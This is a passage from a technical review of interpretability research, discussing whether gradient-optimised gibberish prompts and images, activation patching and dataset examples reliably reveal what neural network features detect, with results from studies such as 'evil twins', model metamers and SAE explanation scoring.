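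Simple classifiers trained at each layer on the last token's activations could tell natural from optimised prompts with high accuracy, even when they used only a few activations. Classifiers that compared two sets of natural prompts did little better than guessing. Part of the difference between natural and optimised prompts could come from the last token itself. The optimised string above ends in `?).`, while the natural prompt ends in a full stop, and the model starts from a different vector for each.

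They expected optimised prompts to depend more on the units that set them apart. To test this, they set the most distinctive units in a layer to zero and examined the effect on the model's ten most likely next tokens. In most layers, the effect was about the same for optimised and natural prompts, and larger than the effect of removing random units. The first and last layers were exceptions in some models.

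This result is compatible with the low overlap that Kervadec and colleagues found, because two inputs can have very different activations even when those differences are not what produces the output. It does weaken the idea that optimised prompts work through a special set of units. But equal damage to both kinds of prompt does not show that the model processes them in the same way. If the distinctive units matter for processing in general, removing them will disrupt any prompt, whatever other units it depends on.

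Melamed and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, and compared the predictions for each pair of prompts. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few layers. The final agreement is expected, because the search had selected prompts that produced the same output. Both language-model studies optimised prompts for the model's output, whereas text meant to activate a feature in a middle layer is optimised for a single number in that layer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the kind of optimised text that EPO produces.

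### Dormant directions

A model may also contain routes that it could use but normally does not. Researchers came across these while editing activations directly, a method known as activation patching. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation pasted in. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component seems to be important for recalling the location. A finer version copies only the part of the activation that lies along one direction v, which has length 1:

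x_B → x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the finer version can succeed with a direction the model does not use. Such a direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the two prompts but does not affect any later component, with a dormant part, which would affect the output if it changed but is normally the same for both prompts. Copying along the combined direction turns the difference in the disconnected part into a change in the dormant part.

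Their illustration is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, so h₃ carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the component of the hidden values along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the component from a run with input 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, although h₃ is still 1.

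They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The model should predict "Mary", and it relies on information about which name came first. They searched two places in the model for a direction carrying this information, then measured how much edits along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

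| What the edit replaced | Feed-forward units in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| One direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for the direction there, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three attention heads important to this task do not read. The direction in the feed-forward units lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing all the units together slightly strengthened the right answer. They concluded that this direction activates a dormant route, while the one in the residual stream is faithful to the model's computation. They also found an effective direction in the feed-forward units after replacing that layer's weights with random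 numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Inputs cause variation along directions that later components ignore, so a direction can represent something real and still have a disconnected part. They also argue that removing this part is a bad test, because the test rejects h₃ in the small network. Without the disconnected part, h₃'s direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this new direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

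This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define copying for vectors of length 1, and at that length the remainder produces the full 5. But the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction does too, because the network has only one output and everything that affects it lies along a single line. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works. In GPT-2 Small, the feed-forward layer writes to 768 dimensions, so a direction can fail the test there.

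Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The edit to the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues regard the lower figure as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% shift in preference significant, since several components often contribute to the same signal. Wu and colleagues got similar figures, about 4% and 70%, when they repeated the experiment. The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores this information, but disagree about whether an effect that requires an artificial edit is an illusion or a discovery about the network.

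### From editing activations to searching for text

Someone who edits activations can set them to any values, but a text search can reach only activations that some string of tokens produces. Wu and colleagues call the set of activations that inputs can produce the data-induced submanifold. In the small network, this set contains only vectors of the form (x, 0, x). The edited state (3, 2, 1) is outside it because no value of x activates h₂. Optimised text therefore cannot have the strictest form of the problem, in which no input could produce the activations.

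A weaker form does carry over, because Makelov and colleagues define "dormant" relative to a set of inputs. A direction is dormant if replacing its value with values it takes on those inputs hardly changes the output, while some other value would change it substantially. A direction that is dormant on natural text may therefore become active on strings that nobody would write.

Suppose the small network had a second input z, which set the value of h₂ and was always 0 in natural data. The output would be 2z + x. If both inputs can range from 0 to 1, the output never exceeds 1 on natural data, but a search would find x = 1 and z = 1, which give an output of 3. The activation ratio would be 3, and two thirds of the activation would come through a route that is never active on natural data. The search would still correctly identify x as a cause.

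Disconnected parts cause a separate problem for claims about a feature's effect on the output. The feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small have 3,072 units but write to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the space of unit activations have no effect on later layers. A text could strongly activate a direction in such a layer mostly through the direction's disconnected part, and that activation would have little effect on the model's output. This is less of a concern in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found no direction that was disconnected from every later component.

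### When a different route matters

An unusual route through the model does not by itself refute the feature reading, because a feature can have several legitimate causes. The Pythia-12B neuron L10.N5 responds to text such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". These consist of different tokens, so the model's first layers must process them differently. A feature that represents a concept has to respond to such varied inputs, so low similarity in early layers is weak evidence against a shared meaning.

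A fairer comparison would take into account how much natural triggers differ from each other. If an optimised string's activations are no further from those for "for example" than the activations for "ejemplo" are, then by that measure the model is not processing the string unusually. It would support the exploit reading if all the natural triggers depended on some group of units in the middle layers and the string did not.

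Anyone who uses an optimised string to infer what the feature detects in natural text assumes that the same cause activates the feature in both. A claim about the feature's response to every possible string does not require this assumption.

Similarity scores cannot establish that the same units activate the feature on natural and optimised text, because the scores include active units that contribute nothing to the feature. Wu and colleagues make a related point, citing research in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on tasks that used it. A better method would use natural passages to find the earlier units whose removal most reduces the feature's activation. Researchers could then remove the same units while the model processes an optimised string and record how the feature's activation changes.

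Suppose removing these units lowers the activation on new natural passages from 7 to 1. If the activation on the string falls from 10 to 2, the string depends largely on the same units as natural text. If it falls only from 10 to 8, most of the activation probably depends on other units. Removing an equal number of random units would show how much of the fall comes from disrupting the model in general. Melamed and colleagues used a similar design, but they chose units that distinguished the two kinds of prompt and measured next-token predictions instead of a feature's activation.

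The test would need natural triggers of several kinds. Removing the units behind the response to "for example" might leave the response to "ejemplo" intact, in which case an optimised string could also keep its activation without being an exploit. Normally inactive components may also take over when researchers remove others, which Makelov and colleagues mention as a known source of false negatives. Even if a string depends on units that natural text never uses, its tokens may still relate to the concept, as "books" and "URL" do in the string for the book website.

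## Does a gibberish string carry content that can be recovered?

A gibberish string may affect a model by an unusual route and still contain information about the search's target. The string for the book website, for example, contained the words "books" and "URL". Researchers can test for such information by checking whether another model or a person can recover it from the string. If several models can, the string isn't merely a quirk of the network used in the search.

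Most of these experiments again use strings optimised for a text or a model's output rather than for a feature's activation. They can show that gibberish can carry content, but a search that maximises a single activation does not directly select for content.

### Strings that models can translate back

The boldest claim comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, who extend the argument of Ilyas and colleagues from images to text. For an ordinary text S, they search for the string x that maximises

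Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M outputs S given x and an instruction t, such as a request to translate x into natural language. The gradient-guided search uses two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. It starts with the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them.

Duan and colleagues applied this to two sets of 100 texts. One set is short facts that GPT-3.5 invented, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", so that no model could answer questions about them from memory. The other is easy school arithmetic problems. They turned only the background text into gibberish and left the questions in ordinary English. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly by the two search models and by five others, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

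| Test | Models | Ordinary text | Shuffled words | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts | Not used in the search | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic | Used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic | Not used in the search | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The shuffled version also contains inserted characters and is the same kind of text the search starts from. In both tests, the optimised strings gave much better results than the shuffled version. In the arithmetic test, the models not used in the search kept about 60% of the accuracy they had on ordinary text, while the search models, Mistral and Vicuna, kept about 40%. If the strings worked only through quirks of the search models, those models should have kept more of their accuracy than the others.

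### The words that survive

The strings still contain much of the original text. One arithmetic problem begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its optimised version starts with `Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collected`, and the full string includes every word and number in the original sentence. To find the total number of arms, a reader has to ignore the extra tokens and work out which number goes with which animal, which is easier if they know that starfish usually have five arms.

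Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings depend on words from the original text. When they started without those words and prevented the search from adding them, the results were much worse. They also removed tokens one at a time and measured the change in the model's final activations. Removing tokens that came from the original text generally had the largest effect.

Surviving words can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled versions contain them too. The search may have put the words into a more helpful order. After the researchers removed the noise, one string reads `a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives`. The search may also have found substitutes for some words. The string about EcoGardens includes `nouvelles`, French for "new", and `packstoff`, from the German for packaging material. To separate these explanations, researchers could delete every token that does not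 come from the source, keep the rest in order and repeat the questions. If accuracy stayed the same, the original words and their order would be enough.

Duan and colleagues instead compared the optimised strings with the original text cut down to its most influential tokens. Llama 3 70B solved 75% of the arithmetic problems from the optimised strings, but 24% from text that kept 70% of the tokens. In their example, however, the shortened text about Carly omits the number 14, so nobody could solve the problem from it. A fairer comparison would keep all the numbers and content words.

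The questions can also supply missing content. "Which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative?" repeats everything in the invented fact except the company's name, so a model only has to find a name in the string. Duan and colleagues found that a model's activations for the string became more similar to those for the original text as it processed the question, especially at words related to the fact. They concluded that the strings may work only in certain contexts. The arithmetic results are better evidence because the answer does not appear in the text and the model has to combine several numbers correctly.

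Models may rely less on word order than people do. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that language models could learn text with heavily altered syntax when trained on it, as long as the text's meaning remained complete. This makes it more plausible that a model could reconstruct a sentence from disordered words, though training on altered text is different from reading a single string.

### Training on gibberish

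Duan and colleagues also used their strings to train models to follow instructions. They took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and replaced the instructions with gibberish, keeping the answers. The resulting models gave a better answer than models trained on ordinary instructions 49.7% of the time on average, where 50% would mean equal quality.

This result is less surprising given *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, in which Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on LIMA's answers without the instructions. These models still won about 43% of comparisons with models trained on both instructions and answers, while models without any such training won less than 5%. Before this training, Llama 2 7B gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the answer to a different instruction about 80% of the time. The training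 therefore seems mainly to teach a model what kind of text to produce, and it can do that without meaningful instructions.

The two studies used different models, so their win rates are not directly comparable. Duan and colleagues did train models on random tokens and on empty instructions, and report that these models did much worse than those trained on gibberish in the same comparisons. Their results on tests with known answers are more mixed:

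| Model and type of question | Ordinary instructions | Gibberish | Random tokens | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.563 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3 8B, free answer | 0.583 | 0.554 | 0.445 | 0.467 |
| Gemma 2 9B, multiple choice | 0.607 | 0.623 | 0.585 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 2 9B, free answer | 0.616 | 0.603 | 0.481 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 70B, multiple choice | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.635 | 0.611 |
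| Llama 3 70B, free answer | 0.809 | 0.799 | 0.631 | 0.662 |

For Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, empty instructions gave the best result and ordinary instructions the worst. Since ordinary instructions didn't help this model, its results can't show whether gibberish contains useful instructions. For Llama 3 70B, gibberish was nearly as good as ordinary instructions and clearly better than random tokens. The gibberish therefore contributed something, but that could be the surviving words, because this experiment didn't compare it with shuffled instructions.

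Duan and colleagues also trained models on gibberish versions of 1,333 arithmetic problems and tested them on gibberish versions of other problems. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the same problems in ordinary English and 11.9% after training with random tokens in place of the problems. The strings therefore have regularities that a model can learn, though these may only be cues for skipping code fragments and putting words back in order.

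### Searches that start without the source's words

A search that starts from meaningless tokens is a better test, because the search must have added any relevant word in the final string. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) started from exclamation marks and searched for twenty-token strings that would make Llama 2 or Vicuna produce a chosen sentence. Their targets included news headlines, lines from corporate emails and the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles.

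On average, only about two of a string's twenty tokens also appeared in the target, and strings that shared more tokens with the target were not significantly more successful. Other tokens indicated what kind of text the target was. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word occurred in the targets, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". A second reader could guess the type of text from these words, but not the particular sentence.

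One of the failed searches shows how specific the content can be. The target was "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza." The search returned

`Kurzt paragraphen einesibt Mosk refue glanceourn}: zweiten finishing Russian seria coastships entitled Studio`

The German "zweiten" means "second", "finishing" is close to "final", and "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio" are easy to connect with the target. Vicuna's response matched the target up to the band, which it described as a post-hardcore band called Glintshake. The first two letters of that name may have come from `glance`. Cherepanova and Zou count this string as a failure because the output was not exact, but it reproduced most of the target's content.

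The model itself supplied much of the sentence. When the target was a random series of tokens, fewer than 3% of searches succeeded. A string only needs to contain enough clues to make the sentence the model's most probable response. A model that has learned different facts might respond to the same clues with a different sentence.

Cherepanova and Zou also measured how much structure the strings had. Llama 2 assigned them as low a probability as random tokens. But they had lower conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain each token is given the one before it. Their entropy was 13.08, compared with 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for ordinary prompts, which puts them about a fifth of the way from random to ordinary text. Some of the gap between these strings and random ones could come from topic words such as "wiki" recurring in many strings.

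### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, which preceded their work on 17 open models, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for gibberish prompts that would have the same effect as natural ones. For each natural prompt, they collected 100 of the model's responses and looked for a string that made those responses as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference between the two prompts' effects with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both prompts give every response the same probability.

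For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found a string that includes `Produ`, `cation`, `stars` and `efect`, with a KL divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the responses, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The gibberish matched the original prompt's effect more closely than GPT-4's sensible paraphrase did. The string for "Name two ways to aerate soil." contains `aerate soil`, `ways` and `két`, the Hungarian word for "two".

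Melamed and colleagues gave 100 strings optimised on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt. The top rating went to 75 of the 100 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna-7B itself. But the searches that produced the strings started from GPT-4's readable guesses at the original prompt, so the strings may have worked on other models because they still contained words from those guesses. Running the same test on shuffled versions of the guesses would show how much those words contribute.

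Another experiment used strings optimised on Pythia models of different sizes. Strings from larger models worked well on smaller ones, but strings from smaller models worked less well on larger ones. Because the optimisation started from arbitrary tokens, leftover words cannot explain this transfer. However, the models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so some of the transfer may come from shared interference, as it did in the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues.

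### Which tokens matter

The strange tokens in the optimised strings were not simply noise around keywords. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token, which generally changed the model's responses more for the optimised strings than for the natural prompts. If the strange tokens were noise, replacing one should usually have made little difference. They also found that adding a fluency penalty made the strings less strange but worse at reproducing the effect of the original prompt.

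The unknown-token marker is an unusual input, so Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tried thousands of replacements. They worked mainly with 208 ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. First they deleted as many tokens as possible without changing the continuation. This shortened 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but 24% of those that remained. Some of the gibberish is therefore there only because the search has to fill a fixed number of places.

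The last token was almost always necessary. It often leads naturally into the continuation, even when the tokens within the string don't normally occur next to each other. For example, one string contains `critics` and ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with a sentence from a film review. Similarly, in the strings for the output token "dog", "Canine" indicates the subject, and "dog" can follow the final "The".

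Next, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common ones. Some tokens, which they call fillers, could be swapped for many unrelated tokens without changing the continuation, but could not be deleted without changing it. Others had only a few substitutes that worked, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. So individual tokens can contribute their ordinary meanings even in an unreadable string.

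That pattern was only a tendency. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In 59% of these cases, the new word was closer in meaning to the replacement token than the old word was, while the same comparison for the original token gave 48%. Shuffling all the tokens except the last almost completely destroyed the original continuation, so the strings are not just unordered collections of keywords.

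These changes had similar effects on natural prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in these prompts without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. The natural prompts were about four times as long as the gibberish ones, which probably made it easier to find unnecessary tokens. Still, dependence on a few tokens does not by itself show that the model is responding to gibberish abnormally.

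The four researchers also marked the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of 2 acceptable substitutes, compared with 15 for the ones they considered replaceable, so their judgements were informative. But they could see the continuation while marking the tokens, whereas someone interpreting an unknown feature has no known answer to work from.

### What people can recover

Vision researchers have tested more directly whether people can work out how a classifier labelled a strange image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 such images, which a classifier had confidently identified as familiar objects. When people chose between the classifier's label and one taken at random from another image, they picked the classifier's label 74% of the time. They also did better than chance when choosing from all 48 labels.

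Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that people chose the classifier's label only about 10% of the time when all 48 labels were available, where chance is 2%. They suspected that people were using superficial features such as colour to rule out unlikely answers. One image that the classifier labelled a volcano contained a bright orange curve, so they offered alternatives that could also fit the curve: a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With randomly chosen alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time.

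Agreement also depended on which image represented a category. Dujmović and colleagues selected two sets of images for the same ten categories, one that people found easy to match with the classifier's label and one that they found difficult. Agreement was well above chance for the easy set and below chance for the difficult one. A few well-chosen examples can therefore make a network's responses seem much more intelligible than they usually are.

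The difficulty of matching optimised text to a feature also depends on the alternatives offered. A reader could easily match `ledger overdue )) invoice unpaid` with a feature for unpaid bills if the alternatives were birds and chess. The match would be harder if the alternatives were accounting software, tax forms and bankruptcy. Only a correct match in the second test would show that the string identifies the feature rather than just its broad subject.

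### Content that only one network can use

A string that no other reader understands could still be meaningful to the model it came from. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence for this. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network, but may look or sound completely different.

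Feather and colleagues made each synthetic input by starting with noise and adjusting it until its activations at one stage of a network matched those of a natural input. They accepted the result only if the match was far closer than between random pairs of natural inputs, and if the network put the synthetic and natural inputs in the same category. Each stage of these networks depends only on the one before, so a close match at one stage also produces a close match at every later stage, but not necessarily at earlier ones.

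People then tried to identify the metamers of images by choosing from sixteen categories. Metamers made by matching an early stage of the network still looked like the original photograph, and people usually recognised them. For metamers made by matching the final stages, people performed close to chance, although the network that generated them classified them as accurately as the originals. Results were similar for networks trained to recognise spoken words and for image networks trained without labels.

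Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard image classifier. Across many networks and stages, people and other networks tended to succeed or fail on the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between inputs that other networks and people do not. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks, which suggests it removes some of these peculiarities.

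Transfer is therefore more informative than its absence. When strings work on models that were not used in the search, as those of Duan and colleagues did, the models must have something in common that explains it. The explanation could be words that survive in the strings, patterns that several models have learned but people do not recognise, or similar overlaps between the models' features. Transfer is good evidence that a string does not just exploit a quirk of one network, but more tests are needed to tell whether what the models share is a meaning.

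A string's failure on another model has more possible explanations. The second model might divide the string into different tokens, lack a fact the first model used to fill in the missing content, or distinguish inputs that the first model treats as the same. For example, a late-stage metamer gives its own network almost all the information the later stages would receive from the original photograph, even if no other network can identify it. Failure to transfer is therefore a good reason to doubt that people can learn a feature's meaning by reading the string, but it does not show that the string is meaningless to the model that produced it.

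## Do optimised inputs help predict responses to natural inputs?

If people can learn what a feature detects from an optimised input, they should be able to predict which unseen natural inputs will activate it. Testing these predictions doesn't require anyone to judge whether a string looks meaningful. It also differs from the ratings of ADAPT's texts, which measured how closely a string resembled a latent's known examples. Vision researchers have tested people this way several times. Optimised images usually helped, but in direct comparisons photographs helped as much or more.

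### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied feature maps in Inception-V1, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. In each trial, participants saw one photograph that activated a feature map very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to say which was which. As a guide, they had nine reference images that strongly activated the feature map and nine that did the opposite. The references were either photographs or images optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues.

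The ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%, and experts did no better than lay participants. Limiting the test to feature maps chosen because they were easy to interpret made no significant difference.

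These results count against the strongest version of the exploit reading. If optimised images only triggered responses unrelated to the ones photographs trigger, participants could only have guessed. But Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by using the most extreme photographs, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than a typical result.

Photographs may have an advantage as a guide to other photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argue that this is fair because the purpose is to explain responses to natural inputs. That is reasonable if "encodes" means "detects". However, the reference and test photographs came from the same dataset, so things that occur together in one set also occur together in the other. Someone who wrongly thinks that an aeroplane detector responds to blue sky will still usually pick the right photograph, so the task rarely penalises the mistake that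 optimisation is supposed to prevent.

### Covering part of a photograph

That mistake leads to wrong answers more often in the experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies. They covered part of each copy with a grey or coloured square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. If one square covered the aeroplane and the other covered only sky, someone who confused a unit that responds to aeroplanes with one that responds to sky would choose wrongly.

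According to the causal argument, optimised images should have been the best guide. People who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no references. But people also scored 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Even the gain over no references was modest, given that always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

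The squares had a fixed size, so one square could cover both a dog's eyes and the surrounding fur. Optimised images might still help people make finer distinctions than this test could measure, but the test showed no sign of the large advantage people had expected from the causal argument.

The advantage photographs had in the earlier experiment also disappeared. Some of that advantage may have come from matching the general appearance of two photographs, which doesn't help when both options are copies of the same photograph. The harder task may also have hidden a real difference.

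### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs on a much larger scale. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models, and about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the references were photographs. Optimised images were less helpful in every model tested with both. Adversarial training, which yields recognisable optimised images, made those images significantly more helpful for one type of network, but photographs remained far better.

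For two of the models, the researchers then used slightly less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimised references. It also fell sharply with photographs as references, but not as far. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the most extreme photographs formed a separate group with a different cause.

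People learned something about the top of the unit's range from either kind of reference, but much less about responses only slightly below it. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a feature usually detects. The theorems on maxima allow for this failure, and the experiment shows that it is common in trained networks.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that optimised images are less helpful because the network processes them differently from photographs through most of its layers. That is plausible, but we would then also expect optimised images to give worse results when participants judged covered photographs. Optimised images did as well as the alternatives in that task.

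### Newer ways of optimising images

Better methods have improved the results for optimised images. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, 174 people judged covered photographs for units in the output layers of three networks. People who saw images made with MACO had about 2 to 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly as people who saw no references. Images made with the older method of Olah and colleagues did not significantly improve the odds.

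Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test on nine inner neurons of ResNet-50 with 42 participants. Participants were 95% accurate with images from Görgün and colleagues' own method, 89% with MACO images and 87% with images from the older method. These figures are hard to interpret because Görgün and colleagues did not report accuracy without references. In a pilot for the MACO study, people without references were right 83% of the time because one of the squares often covered only background, so the MACO researchers changed where they placed the squares.

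Neither study included photographs as references, so we don't know whether the newer images are a better guide than photographs. The comparison matters especially for Görgün and colleagues, who build each image from photographs, because participants might have done just as well with those photographs.

### How researchers score explanations of text features

For a language model, an explanation is usually a sentence such as "references to coffee". A language model writes it after reading a feature's dataset examples. A second language model then sees only the explanation and predicts the feature's activation at every token of some held-out passages. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p:

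r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. OpenAI researchers introduced this method, called simulation, in 2023. In a cheaper version, called detection, the second model only predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and open models together cut the cost about 150-fold.

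The choice of held-out passages can determine the score. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that had been automatically labelled "references to coffee". It fired on "coff" more generally, including in "coffin". Suppose that the held-out text is "She drank coffee" and "They carried the coffin", that each word is one token, and that the latent's activation is 7 on the last word of each sentence and 0 elsewhere. Someone relying on the label would predict 7 for "coffee" and 0 for everything else, and these predictions would have a correlation of 0.65 with the actual activations. With a hundred coffee sentences for every coffin sentence, the correlation would be above 0.99, even though the prediction for "coffin" would still be wrong every time.

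The way researchers cut and mark the passages can also inflate scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing, a variant in which the scoring model judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia had cut its passages so that 91% of the activating ones had their strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, but a rule that used only the number of marks still scored 0.969.

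The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut, although only 16 items per model could have revealed it. The explanations did help in a cleaner test. Chen cut natural passages at random points, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere, and had a model predict the activations of 49 latents. The average correlation was 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them between latents.

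### When dataset examples mislead

Ronge and colleagues found that other labels failed besides the coffee one. A latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on "exposure" in a sentence about photography, and a latent labelled "Morocco" fired on other words containing "mor". The researchers chose these cases by hand, so the cases can't show how often labels are wrong. Another latent with a coffee label behaved as expected in English, German and Japanese.

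Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent, but text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

A label can be wrong because of the examples as well as the language model that wrote it. If a feature responds to "coff" and the corpus mentions coffee far more often than coffins, the strongest examples may all be about coffee. Optimising text to activate the feature might help by producing "coff" in contexts unrelated to coffee. But a reader who saw "coff" in a string of gibberish might still think of coffee, and would need to test natural words such as "coffin" to discover the mistake.

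A different weakness is that an explanation can correctly describe the text that activates a feature even though the feature often fails to fire on similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without written explanations in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

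They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. These failures do not seem to be due to the new passages being poor imitations of the latents' known examples. When people compared passages with a latent's known examples, they judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate it indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

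Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents and 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause is that a specific latent can fire in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics latent may not fire on algebra because another latent covers it. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired rarely or needed a long context, which removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. The figures therefore mainly describe common and fairly simple latents.

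The standard examples are evidence about P(C | f(t) > τ), how often the concept C is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is closer to P(f(t) > τ | C), how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Optimised text doesn't measure either one. But the search that produces it tests and discards thousands of variants, some of which differ from a successful string by only one token. These variants could show what the feature needs in order to fire, though only within an odd string.

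### Comparing explanations directly

No published study seems to have scored explanations written from optimised text against explanations written from dataset examples. The experiment would be straightforward. For each of several hundred features, the same language model would write explanations from different sources, with the same instructions and the same amount of text:

| Source of the explanation | What it would test |
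|---|---|
| Strongest dataset examples | The usual method |
| Random natural passages that activate the feature | Whether it is a mistake to look only at extremes |
| Optimised text without a fluency penalty | Whether unreadable strings help with prediction |
| Optimised text with a fluency penalty | Whether fluency makes the text more useful |
| Half dataset examples, half optimised text | Whether optimised text adds anything to examples |
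| An explanation of a different feature | The score without any relevant information |

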